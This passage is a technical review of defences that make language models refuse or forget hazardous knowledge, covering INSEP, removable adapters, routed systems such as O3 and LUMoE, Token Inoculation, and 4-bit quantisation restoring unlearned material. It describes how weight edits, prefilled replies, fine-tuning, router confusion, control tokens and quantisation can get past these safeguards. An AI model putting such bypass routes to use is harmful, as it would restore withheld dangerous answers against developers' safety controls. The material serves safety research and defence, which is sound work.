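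The other terms preserve the model's behaviour. R trains it on refusals the original model gave to harmful prompts, and C on answers it gave to harmless ones. P trains it to refuse even after the reply has opened with words of agreement, much as JensUn++ trains a model to stop partway through an answer. R and C leave out prompts the original model handled wrongly, so INSEP is meant to protect the existing boundary, not improve it.

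The model must still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, since it refuses one and answers the other. On Llama-3.2-1B, the original line between the averages no longer separated the two groups better than chance, but another linear classifier scored 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An edit based on that classifier failed to remove the refusals.

Brugere and colleagues tested eight models, from one billion to 14 billion parameters, against four kinds of weight edit and one attack that starts the model's reply for it. Averaged over the attacks and models, a classifier's harm score fell from 0.499 to 0.083 on a scale of 0 to 1. They also used a composite score, because a model that writes gibberish causes little harm but is useless:

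composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU accuracy kept

Directness is the share of replies that try to answer the question. For the defended Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest of the three quality scores was 0.936 and MMLU accuracy did not fall, so its score is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87. The undefended model scored 0.47. Across all eight models, the average score was 0.799 with INSEP, 0.563 with the best of the six other defences and 0.469 with no defence. If each model's score uses only the attack that worked best against it, the averages are 0.741 with INSEP, 0.403 with the best other defence and 0.170 with no defence.

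The separability term accounts for only part of the gain. Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B without some of its components:

| Version | Composite score |
|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.878 |
| No refusal term (R) | 0.798 |
| No training on refusing after an agreeable opening (P) | 0.774 |
| No separability term | 0.705 |
| No separability term, random choice of prompts | 0.692 |
| No training on harmless answers (C) | 0.486 |
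| No defence | 0.471 |

Without anything that targets separability, the score was still 0.692, so ordinary training on refusals and harmless answers produced more than half the improvement over the undefended model. When the term for harmless answers was removed, the model often refused harmless requests or became incoherent, though results varied widely between runs.

### INSEP's costs and the attacks it did not face

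INSEP's main drawback was over-refusal. This was worst on Phi-4, where the defended model refused 21.7% of harmless requests. Over-refusal also rose from 4.3% to 11.1% on OLMo-2-1B, although Brugere and colleagues describe the weakness as specific to Phi-4. On Qwen2.5-7B it rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The defence was least effective on Mistral-7B, where its composite score was 0.629, barely above the next best method's 0.614. When Brugere and colleagues scored Mistral by its most successful attack, another defence did slightly better than INSEP.

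The attacks prepared their edits using prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, which could make INSEP look more effective than it is. With unrelated prompts, the harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was only 0.033. A wider search for weak points inside that model raised the worst-case score to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP against the wider search reduced this score to 0.133.

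Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who use optimisation to find a new edit for the defended model. They also did not test non-linear edits, which they expect to appear in future.

The main comparison omits harmful fine-tuning because this attack did not distinguish between the defences. In a small check on Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. The small difference justifies leaving the attack out of a ranking, but it also means INSEP gave almost no protection against someone able to train the model.

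INSEP can protect a model only if the developer merges the adapter into the model and has not already released the original weights. The original weights of all eight tested models are public.

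## Switching suppression on and off: unloading, merging and routing adapters

INSEP protects a model only if the developer merges the adapter, but an operator who runs the model on a private server usually prefers to keep the adapter separate, to use it for only some requests. The server then has to combine the adapter's weights with the model's correctly and select which requests get the adapter.

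### Unloading an adapter, or running it at half strength

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and treat its outputs as the scores of two possible opening words. The first word begins the true answer and the second begins a refusal. With a semicolon marking a new row, let the frozen matrix and a rank-1 adapter be

W₀ = [2 1; 1 0], B = (−2, 2)ᵀ, A = (0.5, 1), so BA = [−1 −2; 1 2]

For the input (1, 1), the frozen matrix gives (3, 1) and the adapter adds (−3, 3), so the adapted layer gives (0, 4). If these two words were the only choices, the refusal's probability would rise from 12% to 98%.

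To unload the adapter, the server stops adding (−3, 3). Training never changed W₀, so the layer outputs (3, 1) again. Every layer likewise returns to its original output on every input, whatever the loss or length of training. The exceptions are adapters like LoKU's, which subtract part of W₀ before training starts.

The server can also multiply the adapter's output by a strength s, so that the layer computes W₀h + sBAh:

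| Strength s | Answer's score | Refusal's score | Probability of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 98% |

At half strength, the adapter adds exactly half as much to the scores, but the refusal already scores well above the true answer. Half strength is still a poor setting for withholding the answer, because a user who asks five times and gets a freshly sampled reply each time has a 79% chance of seeing the true answer at least once.

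A language model passes each layer's output through non-linear functions and many more layers, so its behaviour with the adapter at half strength need not be halfway between its behaviour with the adapter off and fully on, and the operator has to measure it.

### Merging an adapter and subtracting it again

Merging the example adapter gives the single matrix W₀ + BA = [1 −1; 2 2]. Yang and colleagues point out that a merged adapter adds no delay when the model runs. The layer does one multiplication, whereas a separate adapter needs two more, by A and then by B.

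With exact arithmetic, subtracting BA from the merged matrix would restore W₀. But computers store weights with a limited number of significant digits, so rounding during the merge can lose some of the original weight's digits. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, one weight is 0.0123 and the adapter adds 0.111. The exact sum is 0.1233, which the computer stores as 0.123. Subtracting 0.111 then gives 0.0120, about 2% below the original weight.

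Merging an adapter and then subtracting it tends to restore most weights exactly and leave small errors in others. The errors occur mainly in weights that merging makes larger, because the numbers a computer can store lie further apart as they grow. If the merged weight is about as large as the original or smaller, subtracting and rounding usually gives the original back. The errors are not always negligible, because bfloat16, a common format for model weights, keeps only eight binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Rounding the merged weights to 4 bits discards far more detail. The simplest remedy is to merge into a copy and keep the original file.

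### The Recoverability Factor

Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, proposes a score for how completely an operator has undone a change to a model. The Recoverability Factor is

RF = 1 − D(original, restored) / D(original, adapted)

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions on a fixed set of prompts. If an adapted model has a divergence of 0.5 from the original, and an attempt to reverse the change brings this down to 0.1, the factor is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Konduru gives the range as 0 to 1, but a failed attempt that moved the model further away would score below zero.

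He tested it on Qwen2.5 models. In one condition he attached a removable adapter and unloaded it. In the other he changed the model's weights directly, at several intensities.

| Condition | Divergence, 1.5B model | Divergence, 3B model | RF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, after full removal | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Direct weight change, intensity 0.001 | 0.169 | 0.355 | 0 |
| Direct weight change, intensity 0.01 | 6.347 | 8.780 | 0 |
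| Direct weight change, intensity 0.05 | 14.747 | 15.581 | 0 |

The smallest direct change, a divergence of 0.355, was not trivial. It was slightly larger than the divergence in the earlier example about the Australian Border Force, where "Sorry" rose from 5% to 40% as the opening word.

Both scores follow from the set-up, however. Unloading an adapter leaves the same frozen weights, so the divergence has to be zero if the software works. The test is therefore a reasonable check on a deployment, but it shows nothing new about adapters. In the second condition, Konduru kept no copy of the original weights and did nothing to reverse the change. The scores there were zero because the "restored" model was still the changed one.

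Direct training would also score 1 if the operator had saved a checkpoint, because they could copy the old weights back. Konduru acknowledges that his claim of irreversibility assumes no such copy, but the adapter condition has one, since the frozen model is a saved copy of the original. The real advantage of adapters is that they take less storage. Ten behaviours need one large model and ten small files, whereas direct training would need ten more large models.

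Researchers have recovered the original weights almost exactly after a merge by comparing several merged models that shared a base and differed only in their low-rank adapters.

Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison, direct weight changes had a recoverability of 30%, 40% and 10%, not zero, on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Konduru interprets this as recovery getting worse with size, though the 3-billion-parameter model did best. He also reports that the divergence fell below 10⁻⁶ once the adapter's "elimination rate" passed 0.6. If that rate meant scaling the adapter down, the remaining 40% should still have had some effect, as it would in the two-by-two example. Either the rate measures something else or the result contains a mistake.

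None of these tests involved refusals or suppressed facts. For a suppressing adapter, a Recoverability Factor of 1 means that unloading it, on purpose or by accident, brings back every withheld answer. Konduru also leaves open how a system with several adapters should choose among them.

### Letting a detector choose

An operator can turn the adapter on or off for each user, for example by unloading it only for approved researchers. Routing makes this choice for each request. A detector first estimates whether the request concerns suppressed material, and the server runs the adapter if it does. Otherwise, the frozen model answers alone.

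Applying the adapter only when a detector flags a question limits the harm a clumsy adapter can do. Suppose an adapter refuses 60% of the harmless questions it sees, but the detector wrongly flags only 5% of harmless questions. The system then refuses 3% of them (0.05 × 60%). The detector thus prevents many of the mistaken refusals that a retention term would otherwise have to prevent.

The price is that a missed request goes to a model with no suppression at all. Suppose the frozen model answers 95% of the forbidden questions, the adapter lets 1% through, and the detector misses 3%. The share that gets answered is

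0.03 × 95% + 0.97 × 1% = 2.85% + 0.97% = 3.8%

The detector's mistakes cause three quarters of these answers. Even a perfect adapter would reduce the total only to 2.85%, so testing the adapter alone can make such a system look safer than it is.

### O3: one adapter and a detector for each request to forget

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, built a routed system called O3 for operators who receive successive unlearning requests and have no retain set. They train a single rank-8 adapter with cross-entropy on refusals such as "I don't know" or on random labels. The loss has no term penalizing the old answer. NSRU's ablation suggests that such an adapter makes the model refuse but leaves most of the answer in place.

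When a new request arrives, the same adapter trains further, with a penalty on reusing its old output directions:

L = L_refusal + 0.1‖B_oldᵀB_new‖²

(Here B is the matrix that writes the output; Gao and colleagues swap the letters A and B.) The penalty is meant to stop the latest request from interfering with earlier ones, and it is zero if every new output direction is perpendicular to every old one. But a single adapter that moved entirely into new directions would no longer use the ones that carried the earlier suppression, so the penalty can't be very strong.

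The detector is a separate, much smaller language model, RoBERTa-large, with its own small adapter for each request to forget. It learns only from the forget set, and treats everything else as out of distribution, meaning unlike the data it knows. Training hides 15% of the tokens in each forget example and teaches the detector to match the damaged text to its original and not to other examples. A new question then goes through four steps:

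1. At every layer, the detector measures how far the question lies from the average forget example, allowing for how widely those examples spread. It combines this with the question's similarity to the closest single example.
2. It collects the layers' scores into one vector.
3. It measures the distance d from this vector to the surface of a sphere fitted around the forget examples' vectors.
4. It turns d into a strength w for the suppressing adapter.

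The last step uses the formula

w = σ(10(1 − |p − p′|))

Here p is the share of the fitted forget distribution that lies below distance d, and p′ is the share that lies below the mirror image of d across the median. For a typical forget question, both are close to 0.5, so w is about σ(10), which is almost 1. For a question far outside the forget set, p is 1 and p′ is 0, so w is σ(0), which is 0.5.

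As printed, the formula keeps the adapter running at half strength or more, even on questions unrelated to the forget set. Gao and colleagues also write that it makes more sense to detach the adapter when the weight is low, so their code probably has a cut-off that the formula omits. Their results also suggest this, because after the first two requests, accuracy on questions about real authors was identical to the original model's, which would be strange if the adapter were always running at half strength or more.

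O3 was tested on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, using the 1%, 5% and 10% forget sets as three successive requests. Unlike O3, the rival methods trained all the weights and had retained data. Accuracy after the third request was as follows:

| Questions | Original model | O3 | SOGD | SOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, used in training | 85.3% | 15.5% | 17.4% | 34.5% |
| Forget set, not used in training | 90.0% | 19.7% | 21.7% | 40.0% |
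| Retained writers | 85.8% | 84.9% | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| Real authors | 89.0% | 88.8% | 77.0% | 86.7% |
| World facts | 86.3% | 86.1% | 82.1% | 84.2% |

O3 lost less than one percentage point on everything it was supposed to retain, a strong result for a method trained without retained examples. SOGD suppressed the forget set almost as well but did much more damage to retained performance. Running the detector added 5.6% to the computation.

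O3 was less successful on CLINC150, a test of sorting users' requests into 150 types. Accuracy on the material to be forgotten began at about 100% and fell to 10.3% in the first round, but only to 50.5% in the second and 40.6% in the third. These scores do not separate questions that the detector missed from questions on which the adapter ran and failed, so they do not show which part needs fixing.

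O3 also has to run one detector for each request to forget, and it uses the highest strength any of them gives, so a single false alarm is enough to switch the adapter on. If each detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless questions, independently of the others, ten detectors together would flag about 18%. The figure would be lower if their mistakes were correlated.

### LUMoE: a separate adapter for each group of subjects

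LUMoE gives each group of subjects its own adapter, so training a new one can't change the earlier ones. Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) developed it in *MLUBench* for models that take both images and text. Their benchmark has 127 well-known subjects, such as Jupiter and Taylor Swift, with 5,105 images and 15,414 questions and answers. They divided the subjects into four tasks, A to D, each with some subjects to forget and some to keep, and trained one adapter per task to refuse.

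The router is another large model, GLM-4V-Plus, which receives the image and the question. It first picks one of nine classes, such as animals or films, and then a subject from that class. The server looks the subject up in the lists of forgotten names and loads the matching adapter. If the router cannot make a confident choice, it outputs "None" and the original model answers.

GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 2, for clean refusals on the forgotten subjects and correct answers on the retained ones. Scores here are fractions of the maximum. The benchmark's "forget quality" is this refusal score, not TOFU's p-value. With LLaVA-7B, LUMoE scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on refusals and between 0.88 and 0.94 on retained subjects. Its scores on the first task stayed the same after three more tasks. The first-task refusal score for gradient ascent, which kept changing one model, fell from 0.38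 to 0.01.

LUMoE's stability, like Konduru's exact recovery, follows from the design, since training the adapter for task B doesn't change the one for task A. A more informative comparison removes the router and trains a single model to refuse all four groups in turn. That model's score on the first task's retained subjects fell from 0.51 to 0.27 as it refused more often, even on subjects it was meant to keep. But its learning rate was also less than a tenth of that used for LUMoE's adapters, so the missing router may not explain the whole gap.

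Changing the router while keeping the same adapters shows what routing errors cost:

| Router | Lowest refusal score on any task | Lowest retained score on any task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-Plus | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o evidently sent more forgotten subjects to the original model, and Gemini sent more retained subjects to an adapter. Li and colleagues also tried two small open models as routers, with average accuracies of 97.1% and 98%. The score on task B's retained subjects still dropped from 0.88 to 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other, while scores on the other three tasks hardly changed, so the errors must have been concentrated in task B. That task keeps cartoons such as *One Piece* and *Naruto* but forgets *Dragon Ball*, and a small router could easily confuse them.

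Sending uncertain requests to the original model protects its usefulness but weakens the suppression, because a user who confuses the router gets the frozen model without the adapter. An operator worried about dangerous requests would do better to send uncertain cases to the adapter and accept more refusals. Li and colleagues tried one set of jailbreak prompts, and no refusal score fell below 0.95. They also tried four rewordings of every question, which mostly made no difference, though one lowered task D's score to 0.80. They leave attacks on the router itself for future work.

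Some questions could get past this router without any trick. Steven Spielberg is on the list of people to forget, but his film *Jaws* isn't on any list. If a user asks who directed *Jaws*, the router would probably output "None" and the original model would name him. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much the request to forget him was supposed to cover.

When two tasks match the same request, LUMoE merges both adapters. In a longer version of the test, refusals still scored 1.00 on every task with all five adapters combined. The adapters all train the model to refuse, so they reinforce one another. For the same reason, combining them may make the model refuse harmless questions more often, but the experiment measured only refusals of questions about forgotten subjects.

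LUMoE also avoids the rounding problem, because it merges adapters into a copy of the base model and leaves the original unchanged. The copy takes up as much memory as the original, and each adapter adds about 170 megabytes of storage. Routing a question takes around two seconds and merging an adapter takes around four. That is a long wait for a chat user, although the server keeps recently merged models ready.

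Both systems need a lasting record of what they suppress. LUMoE stores the names, and O3 stores numerical representations of the forget examples, which it compares with each new question. A private person who has asked an operator to forget them may not want to be kept on a permanent list of such people.

### Adapters that hold the knowledge

Adapters can also supply restricted knowledge instead of suppressing it. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) divides a collection of documents among a set of low-rank adapters and combines the adapters according to each user's permissions. A company could train one adapter on its personnel files and another on its contracts, and load the first only for the personnel department. If it has to remove some documents, it can delete the adapter trained on them and train a replacement on that adapter's remaining documents.

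Unloading such an adapter takes answers away, so mistakes have the opposite result:

| Event | Adapter that holds the suppression | Adapter that holds the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The server fails to load it | The model gives the withheld answers | The model lacks the answers |
| The router loads it by mistake | Harmless requests may meet a refusal | A user may see restricted material |
| The operator deletes every copy | The suppression is gone and the knowledge remains | The knowledge is gone, unless it is also stored elsewhere |
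| Someone steals the frozen model alone | They have the knowledge | They do not have it |

For a company's own documents, the second arrangement is clearly safer. Deleting the adapter can actually erase the facts it learned, provided that the frozen model doesn't already know them and no other adapter has learned them from a different document. An operator therefore can't use this arrangement to withhold what a model learned in pretraining, which is the kind of knowledge that WMDP tests. To withhold that knowledge the same way, a developer would have to steer the dangerous material into a removable module during pretraining.

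### A control token in place of an adapter: Token Inoculation

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) switch suppression on and off through the text that the model reads. Their method, Token Inoculation, adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains the model to give hazardous answers after that token and to refuse without it. The method trains the model's own weights, so there is no adapter to unload.

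The first stage continues pretraining on 5,000 of the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, mixed with general text. A program scores each sentence by how closely its wording resembles a list of terms for manipulating organisms, as opposed to clinical terms, and puts the token before the 40.5% of sentences that score above a threshold. The second stage uses 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token just before the correct answer, 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token, and about 7,000 ordinary examples. The training loss excludes the token, so the model never learns to write it.

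Without the token, Qwen2.5-14B scored 17.9% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 79.2% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. The average of its MMLU scores for biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. The WMDP score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The 79.2% comes from the model before this training, not the trained model with the token present, so the drop doesn't measure how fully the token restores the answers.

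Training on the hazardous answers as well as the refusals made the boundary more precise. A version trained on the same refusals and ordinary examples, but no hazardous answers, scored 1.9% on WMDP, and its MMLU average fell to 47.9%. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and let the models write freely, Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the MMLU virology questions. The version trained without hazardous answers refused 94.7% and 48.2%, respectively. Token Inoculation therefore refused fewer legitimate virology questions, but its over-refusal is still serious.

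To test whether the knowledge itself helped, they varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that knew more when the token was present also distinguished better between hazardous and harmless questions when it was absent, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. If the pattern holds for other methods, erasing knowledge partly conflicts with refusing precisely, and an adapter over an intact model has an advantage in precise refusal.

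A user who learns the token gains nothing by typing it into a question. In a separate test, the model refused 86.3% of WMDP questions normally and 88.8% with the token in the question. The refusal rate rose to 97.3% when the public version of the software didn't recognise the token and split it into ordinary characters. In the training examples, the token came at the start of the answer, where only the operator can write on an ordinary server. The protection therefore depends more on controlling that position than on keeping the token secret. An interface that lets users supply the opening words of the reply could give them that control, so Lee and colleagues advise operators to keep the token out of anything a caller can send.

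If the server omits the token by mistake, the model refuses, whereas a server that fails to load a suppressing adapter lets the model answer. Token Inoculation therefore has the safer default. But the hazardous knowledge stays in the model's weights, and someone who obtained them could insert the token wherever they liked, a case Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude. Switching the token on also doesn't restore the original model, because training has changed the weights used for every request. An operator who wants the original back needs a saved copy.

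## Whether suppression survives 4-bit quantisation

Compressing a model can undo the suppression even when the operator loads the right adapter for every request. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation saves this memory by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. The rounding can unintentionally bring back withheld answers, because suppression often changes the weights by much less than the gap between two allowed values.

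### How rounding hides a small change

Four bits can represent 16 values. Suppose the weights in a block run from −0.08 to 0.08 and the allowed values are evenly spaced across that range. The step between neighbouring values is 0.16/15, or about 0.0107. Two neighbouring values are 0.0267 and 0.0373, and the rounding boundary is halfway between them at 0.0320.

A weight of 0.0300 rounds to 0.0267. If suppression raises it by 0.001, to 0.0310, it still rounds to 0.0267 and the change disappears. If suppression raises it by 0.006, to 0.0360, it rounds to 0.0373. A weight that started at 0.0315 would have crossed the boundary with the smaller change too. When weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, the chance of crossing is the size of the change divided by the step:

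- change of 0.001: 0.001/0.0107 ≈ 9%
- change of 0.006: 0.006/0.0107 ≈ 56%

At 8 bits there are 256 allowed values and the step is about 0.0006, so even the smaller change always alters the rounded weight.

Weights that do cross a rounding boundary move by a whole step. If 1,000 weights each rise by 0.001 and the step is 0.0107, about 94 of them jump by one step, and the total increase is still about 1. Rounding therefore makes a small change uneven and noisy. Finding out whether the suppression has gone requires testing the quantised model, because counting the weights that round to their old values doesn't settle it.

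### The 2024 finding

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on MUSE, a benchmark in which a model must forget either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from this forget set matches the original. The knowledge score measures how well the model answers questions about the forget set, and the utility score measures the same for material the model should retain. All three scores run from 0 to 100.

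They trained all the weights with gradient ascent or NPO, mostly with a retention term. This was either ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty. Across the methods with a retention term, models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before quantisation and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. On the books, the scores were:

| Training | Verbatim: full precision, 8-bit, 4-bit | Utility: full precision, 8-bit, 4-bit |
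|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8, 99.0, 85.3 | 66.9, 65.7, 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0, 0.8, 17.9 | 44.2, 43.7, 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0, 12.4, 75.6 | 33.7, 35.1, 51.3 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4, 0.9, 66.0 | 58.6, 50.5, 53.2 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4, 11.7, 70.9 | 35.1, 23.4, 50.4 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the result for gradient ascent with KL as a rise from 13% to 89%. The 89% is 75.6 as a percentage of the quantised original's 85.3, not of 99.8. Two quantisers that use sample text to reduce rounding error gave almost the same results as plain rounding on the news articles.

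Rounding apparently cancelled most of the training, including the damage the training had done. The best evidence is the utility score. Rounding normally damages a model, but here it raised utility from 33.7 to 51.3, almost exactly the quantised original's score. Gradient ascent without a retention term stayed at zero on the verbatim score, but only because the model had become useless.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of suppression to small weight changes. Developers suppress knowledge at learning rates of around 10⁻⁵ or lower to avoid damaging the model, and the retention term limits the changes further. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured the changes after gradient ascent with retain training on Llama-2-7B. The average was about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights had not changed at all. At least 99.94% of weights stayed in the same 4-bit interval, though the paper used a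 single step size for each matrix or for the whole model, which is much coarser than using one for each small block. With the step of 0.0107 from the example, an average change of 0.00003 would still move only about 0.3% of weights to a different interval. Quantising the model raised its verbatim score on the news articles from 0 to 24.4 and its utility from 0.7 to 49.0.

Their remedy was an output margin that penalises any logit on a forget example that differs from the original model's by less than 0.5, on the argument that a large change in output requires large changes in the weights. But small weight changes can together exceed that margin, since 4,096 changes of 0.00015, all pushing the same way on inputs of size 1, add up to 0.61. Every version that had brought the verbatim score below 2 rebounded to at least 24 when quantised to 4 bits. A margin that protects a refusal at 16 bits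 may therefore fail to protect it at 4 bits.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that training leaves the model in a narrow region of weights where suppression works, and that rounding error pushes it out, without necessarily returning the weights to their old values. Both effects may occur, but the recovery in utility fits cancellation better, because merely disturbing the weights would rarely repair a damaged model.

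Both groups reduced the rebound, but their methods also lowered scores on other measures. Zhang and colleagues used larger learning rates on only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For gradient ascent with KL on the books, this reduced the 4-bit verbatim score from 75.6 to 16.4, but also reduced utility from 51.3 to 35.5. With retain training in place of KL, a truthfulness score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 before any quantisation. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding of the most sensitive weights during training, which alone reduced the same verbatim score to 6.2, with utility of 32.2.

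Some other unlearning methods largely survive 4-bit quantisation. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that quantisation restored a little knowledge in Llama-2-7B, restored none in Gemma-7B, and made Qwen2-7B forget more. *KUDA* (2026), whose method also works on the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a margin-based method's knowledge score rose from 19.4 to 28.8 on the news articles, but neither score rose on the books. The risk of recovery evidently depends on how a method changes the weights, and an adapter changes them differently from ordinary training.

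### Why an adapter might make larger changes

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposed training an adapter so that the change would be large enough to survive rounding. They argue that the low rank limits how the update can distort the model, so a developer can train harder without ruining it. They used learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. A developer can also make the change larger by raising the constant α, which multiplies the whole update, or by attaching the adapter to only a few layers, which then have to change more.

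In a rank-16 adapter, each entry of BA is the sum of 16 products. If the relevant entries of A are 0.01 and those of B are 0.02, each product is 0.0002, and 16 of them with the same sign total 0.0032. Products with mixed signs would partly cancel. For the same-sign total, setting α/r to 2 changes the weight by 0.0064 and gives it a 60% chance of crossing a boundary in the example above, while setting α/r to 0.5 changes it by 0.0016 and gives it a 15% chance.

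None of this guarantees a larger change in the weights. The learning rate applies to A and B separately, so it is not directly comparable with a rate applied to the full matrix. If a developer doubles α, training may settle on smaller entries in A and B. Abitante and colleagues did not report how much the weights changed, which would have tested the explanation directly.

There is some evidence for concentrating changes in a few layers. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) trained only selected layers of a small Llama model, without adapters. They report that 5.6% of the edited weights crossed a 4-bit boundary, compared with 0.7% to 0.9% when they trained the whole model. However, they also report that the median change in the selected layers was 1.18 times half a quantisation step. By their definition of crossing, that would put more than half of the weights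 over a boundary, so at least one figure must measure something else. In any case, the best settings in Abitante and colleagues' own search had adapters on all the linear layers. Their update was therefore spread across layers, though confined to a few directions in each matrix.

### The test on Llama-2-7B

They used Llama-2-7B, the two MUSE datasets, and gradient ascent or NPO with the same two retention terms as Zhang and colleagues. They chose the retention term's weight for training the whole model and reused it for the adapters, but searched over the adapters' rank, scaling, learning rate and training time. After training, they merged each adapter into the 16-bit weights and rounded the result.

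The table gives scores at 16 bits and then at 4 bits. Lower is better for verbatim and knowledge scores, and higher is better for utility.

| Objective | What they trained | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility | News: verbatim | News: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 | 56.9 → 46.4 | 55.2 → 49.7 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | All weights | 0.0 → 0.0 | 36.3 → 28.8 | 68.7 → 53.8 | 52.2 → 42.1 | 49.6 → 40.1 |
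| Gradient ascent + retain training | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.0 | 37.7 → 26.4 | 61.9 → 53.2 | 46.5 → 40.2 | 47.8 → 44.8 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | All weights | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 | 49.0 → 43.4 | 52.1 → 44.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 | 52.3 → 41.7 | 52.3 → 47.8 |
| NPO + retain training | All weights | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 | 26.9 → 23.9 | 48.9 → 44.0 |
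| NPO + retain training | Adapter | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 | 46.4 → 37.8 | 48.6 → 46.4 |
| NPO + KL | All weights | 51.4 → 38.7 | 31.2 → 26.0 | 60.3 → 48.5 | 24.0 → 22.1 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
| NPO + KL | Adapter | 16.8 → 17.0 | 26.5 → 24.3 | 41.8 → 42.0 | 35.7 → 28.2 | 40.9 → 40.0 |

The adapters' suppression survived quantisation. No verbatim score rose by more than 0.3 points, and the knowledge scores stayed level or fell. The clearest success was gradient ascent with the KL penalty on the books. The adapter kept both scores near zero at 4 bits and gave higher utility than training all the weights (50.3 against 44.1). A measure of whether an attacker could tell that the books had been in the training data also moved from −25.7 to −5.9. A model that never saw the books would score 0. NPO with retain training on the books had the largest gain in 4-bit utility, at 7.9 points.

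But in Abitante and colleagues' study, training all the weights did not cause a rebound either. Verbatim scores on the books stayed at zero or fell after quantisation, whereas Zhang and colleagues' scores rose sharply with the same objectives. The two groups must have trained quite differently, since gradient ascent with KL gave a verbatim score of 13.0 in one study and 0.0 in the other before quantisation. Abitante and colleagues therefore show that suppression from a merged adapter can survive 4-bit quantisation, but not that the adapter prevented a rebound that would otherwise have happened.

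The news results provide little evidence about whether suppression by gradient ascent survives quantisation, because those models had hardly suppressed the articles before quantisation. With NPO on the news, the adapter was clearly worse at suppression than training all the weights. With retain training, the 4-bit verbatim score was 37.8 for the adapter and 23.9 for all the weights. With KL, the scores were 28.2 and 22.1, and the adapter also had lower utility.

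The adapters also had weaknesses on the books. With NPO and KL, the adapter's utility hardly changed under quantisation, but it was already low, and at 4 bits it was still 6.5 points below the result for training all the weights. With NPO and retain training, the adapter made the model less likely to recite the books but no worse at answering questions about them, with a 4-bit knowledge score of 36.6 compared with 36.4 for the quantised original.

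The knowledge score of zero is also well below what erasure alone would produce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model retrained without the books still scored 24.1 at 4 bits, perhaps partly because the retain set was a fan wiki about the same stories.

Abitante and colleagues tested 8-bit quantisation only on models with all weights trained, and most scores stayed within a few points of their 16-bit values. An adapter that survives 4-bit rounding should usually survive 8-bit rounding, which is finer, but they did not test this. They also did not train any refusals, and the wording of a refusal might be more fragile than the suppression behind it.

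### Merging before rounding, or keeping the adapter separate

An operator can combine an adapter with quantisation in two main ways. With Q for rounding, and leaving out the scaling constant, the layer's weights are

- merged first: Q(W₀ + BA)
- kept separate: Q(W₀) + BA

Abitante and colleagues tested only the merged version. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.0300 with an update of 0.001 becomes 0.0267 if the operator merges the adapter before quantising, and the update has no effect. If the operator keeps the adapter separate at 16 bits, the result is 0.0267 + 0.001 = 0.0277. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) points out that the update is never rounded in this arrangement, so even a small one survives. The masking that Zhang and colleagues describe therefore cannot occur.

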